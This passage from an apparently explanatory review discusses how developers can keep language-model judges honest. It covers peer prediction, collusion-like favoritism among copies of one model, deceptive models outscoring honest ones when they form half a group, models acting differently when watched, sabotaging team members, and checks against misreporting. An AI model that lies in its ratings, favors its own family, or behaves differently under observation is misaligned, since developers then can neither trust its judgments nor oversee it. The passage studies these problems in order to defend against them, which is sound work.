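Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome are usually low. But with the largest expert, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. A developer who already has a capable judge with no reason to lie would do better to use that judge directly.

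The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy also varies by subject. Across the topics within a field, it was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method therefore has the least support in subjects where computers can't check the answers, which is where developers need it most.

Neither theorem covers groups of liars. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once they made up half the group. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest models still scored higher when half the group lied, but results were mixed when three out of four did. The researchers also tested a model that ordinary training on human ratings had made misleading, without any instruction to deceive, and weaker experts again did better.

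In all these experiments, the models answered questions and did not rate one another. A developer could apply the same rule to ratings by scoring Bo's verdict on Anna according to how well it predicts Carla's and David's verdicts. If that score were Bo's whole reward, it would not have to outweigh a competing prize. If the verdicts also decided which model to release, and this influenced Bo's verdicts, the score would have to outweigh what Bo could gain by lying, just as a payment must when the raters are people.

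### Shared errors and copies of one model

Averaging several ratings reduces error only if the raters make different mistakes. If ten raters' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is only as accurate as that of 1.8 independent raters. Language models often learn from the same text, so a panel of ten models may be much less accurate than ten independent raters.

Peer prediction has the same problem. It scores Bo's answer by how well it helps to predict Carla's and David's, so a wrong answer that all three share earns a good score.

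Jiang and colleagues compared a pool of ten different models with a pool of ten copies of one model. After training, the best model from the diverse pool scored 18.5 per cent higher on average over three tasks. The ten different models were all versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model with different further training, so even modest diversity seems to help. However, the researchers measured the performance of the final models, not the accuracy of the ratings.

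Copies of one model also complicate the incentives. If four copies of Bo compete only with one another, it makes no difference to the developer which one wins. If they compete with other models, any preference for their own style can lead them to favor one another, as a collusion ring would, without agreeing to. Three of the six models on the leaderboard by Gao and colleagues were versions of GPT-4o, and each still ranked the other two when the researchers left out self-rankings.

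In one of the pools that Hahn and colleagues used, at least five of the nine models were versions of the same Qwen model. When one of these was in a duel with a model from outside the family, four of the seven judges were also from the family. A developer could stop models from judging others in their family, or put each family in one group under a partition rule, as an organiser would with friends. In that pool, excluding family members would have left only three judges for such a duel.

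### How the remedies differ for people and models

| Remedy | With people | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the stake | Contestants still want the prize | The developer can keep winning out of the reward |
| Truthfulness payment | Must outweigh the gain from lying | Can be the whole reward |
| Impartial rule | Contestants must understand and trust it | Training works without the model's trust |
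| Public reporting | Some people fear looking like cheats | No good reason to expect such a fear |
| Hiding names | Protects reporters, but also liars | Easy, though models may recognise a style |
| Testing with and without a stake | Expensive and hard to repeat | Cheap enough to repeat after every round of training |

Impartial rules benefit most when models replace people as raters. A person who doesn't understand the permutation rule may mark down rivals just in case. A model in training doesn't need to understand the rule, because giving rivals low ratings can't increase its reward. It may still have learned the habit from human writing or from earlier training that rewarded harsh ratings.

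An impartial rule doesn't reward accurate ratings either, and training a model to answer questions can also change how it rates answers. A developer can prevent this change by saving a copy of each model before training and using only the saved copies as judges. But the copies can't get better at judging, and they may struggle to judge answers from models that have since become more capable.

Of the remedies, concern for reputation transfers least well to AI models. Some models behave differently when they think someone is watching, but this effect is weaker than the dislike of being suspected that seems to restrain people. The reputation scores in the duels can't replace this concern because they reward winning. To reward honest judging, a developer would need to score each model's accuracy as a judge separately, using some answers whose quality is already known.

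Asking a model whether it intends to cheat is a weak safeguard, because training can lead a model to misreport without planning to. It is more reliable to compare the ratings it gives when it has a stake in the outcome with those it gives when it has none.

### Known answers and raters with no stake

Answers of known quality let a developer catch errors as well as lies. Suppose a model judges 80 per cent of answers correctly when it has no stake in the result, and the developer wants to detect a fall to 70 per cent when the model has a stake. About 290 answers, each rated under both conditions, would give at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop. At 15 minutes per answer, an expert would need about 73 hours to assess them all. The developer can reuse the answers to test other models.

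The known answers must look like all the others, because a model that recognises them from a public benchmark could rate them accurately and misreport on the rest. Accuracy on one subject is also weak evidence of accuracy on another. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert for peer prediction by testing candidates on questions with known answers, but an expert that works well in mathematics might be useless for general knowledge.

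The alternative is to use a rater that isn't competing. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Among Us*, added a harmful model to teams of five and compared ways of limiting the damage. In some teams, the members voted to exclude suspects, while in others an outside model scored everyone's first answers and removed the worst performers. Outside supervision worked better, restoring about 97 per cent of the original performance on average. One of the supervisors was no larger than the team members, so its advantage did not depend on greater ability. The harmful models were sabotaging the work rather than competing for a prize, but an outside rater should help against rivals for the same reason, which is that its own position isn't at stake.

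Hernandez and colleagues also tried replacing the panel with outside graders of 34 and 40 billion parameters. Scores improved, but the models no longer learned from acting as both authors and judges. Having both graders score all 45 answers to each question would take about three and a half times as much computation as having the three small models grade one another, assuming computation rises in proportion to model size.

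Peer prediction also takes more computing time than a single AI judge. Qiu and colleagues estimate that one evaluation on their questions takes 20 to 80 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 10 to 30 for the judge. Both cost much less than human experts.

Developers of the strongest models have a harder problem, because any outside model is likely to be weaker and may miss a deceptive answer. An outside model can also have a hidden stake if it belongs to the same family as a contestant or if its developer sells a competing product. For a release decision, human experts could check a random sample of the outside model's ratings, including some from subjects that have no automatic test.
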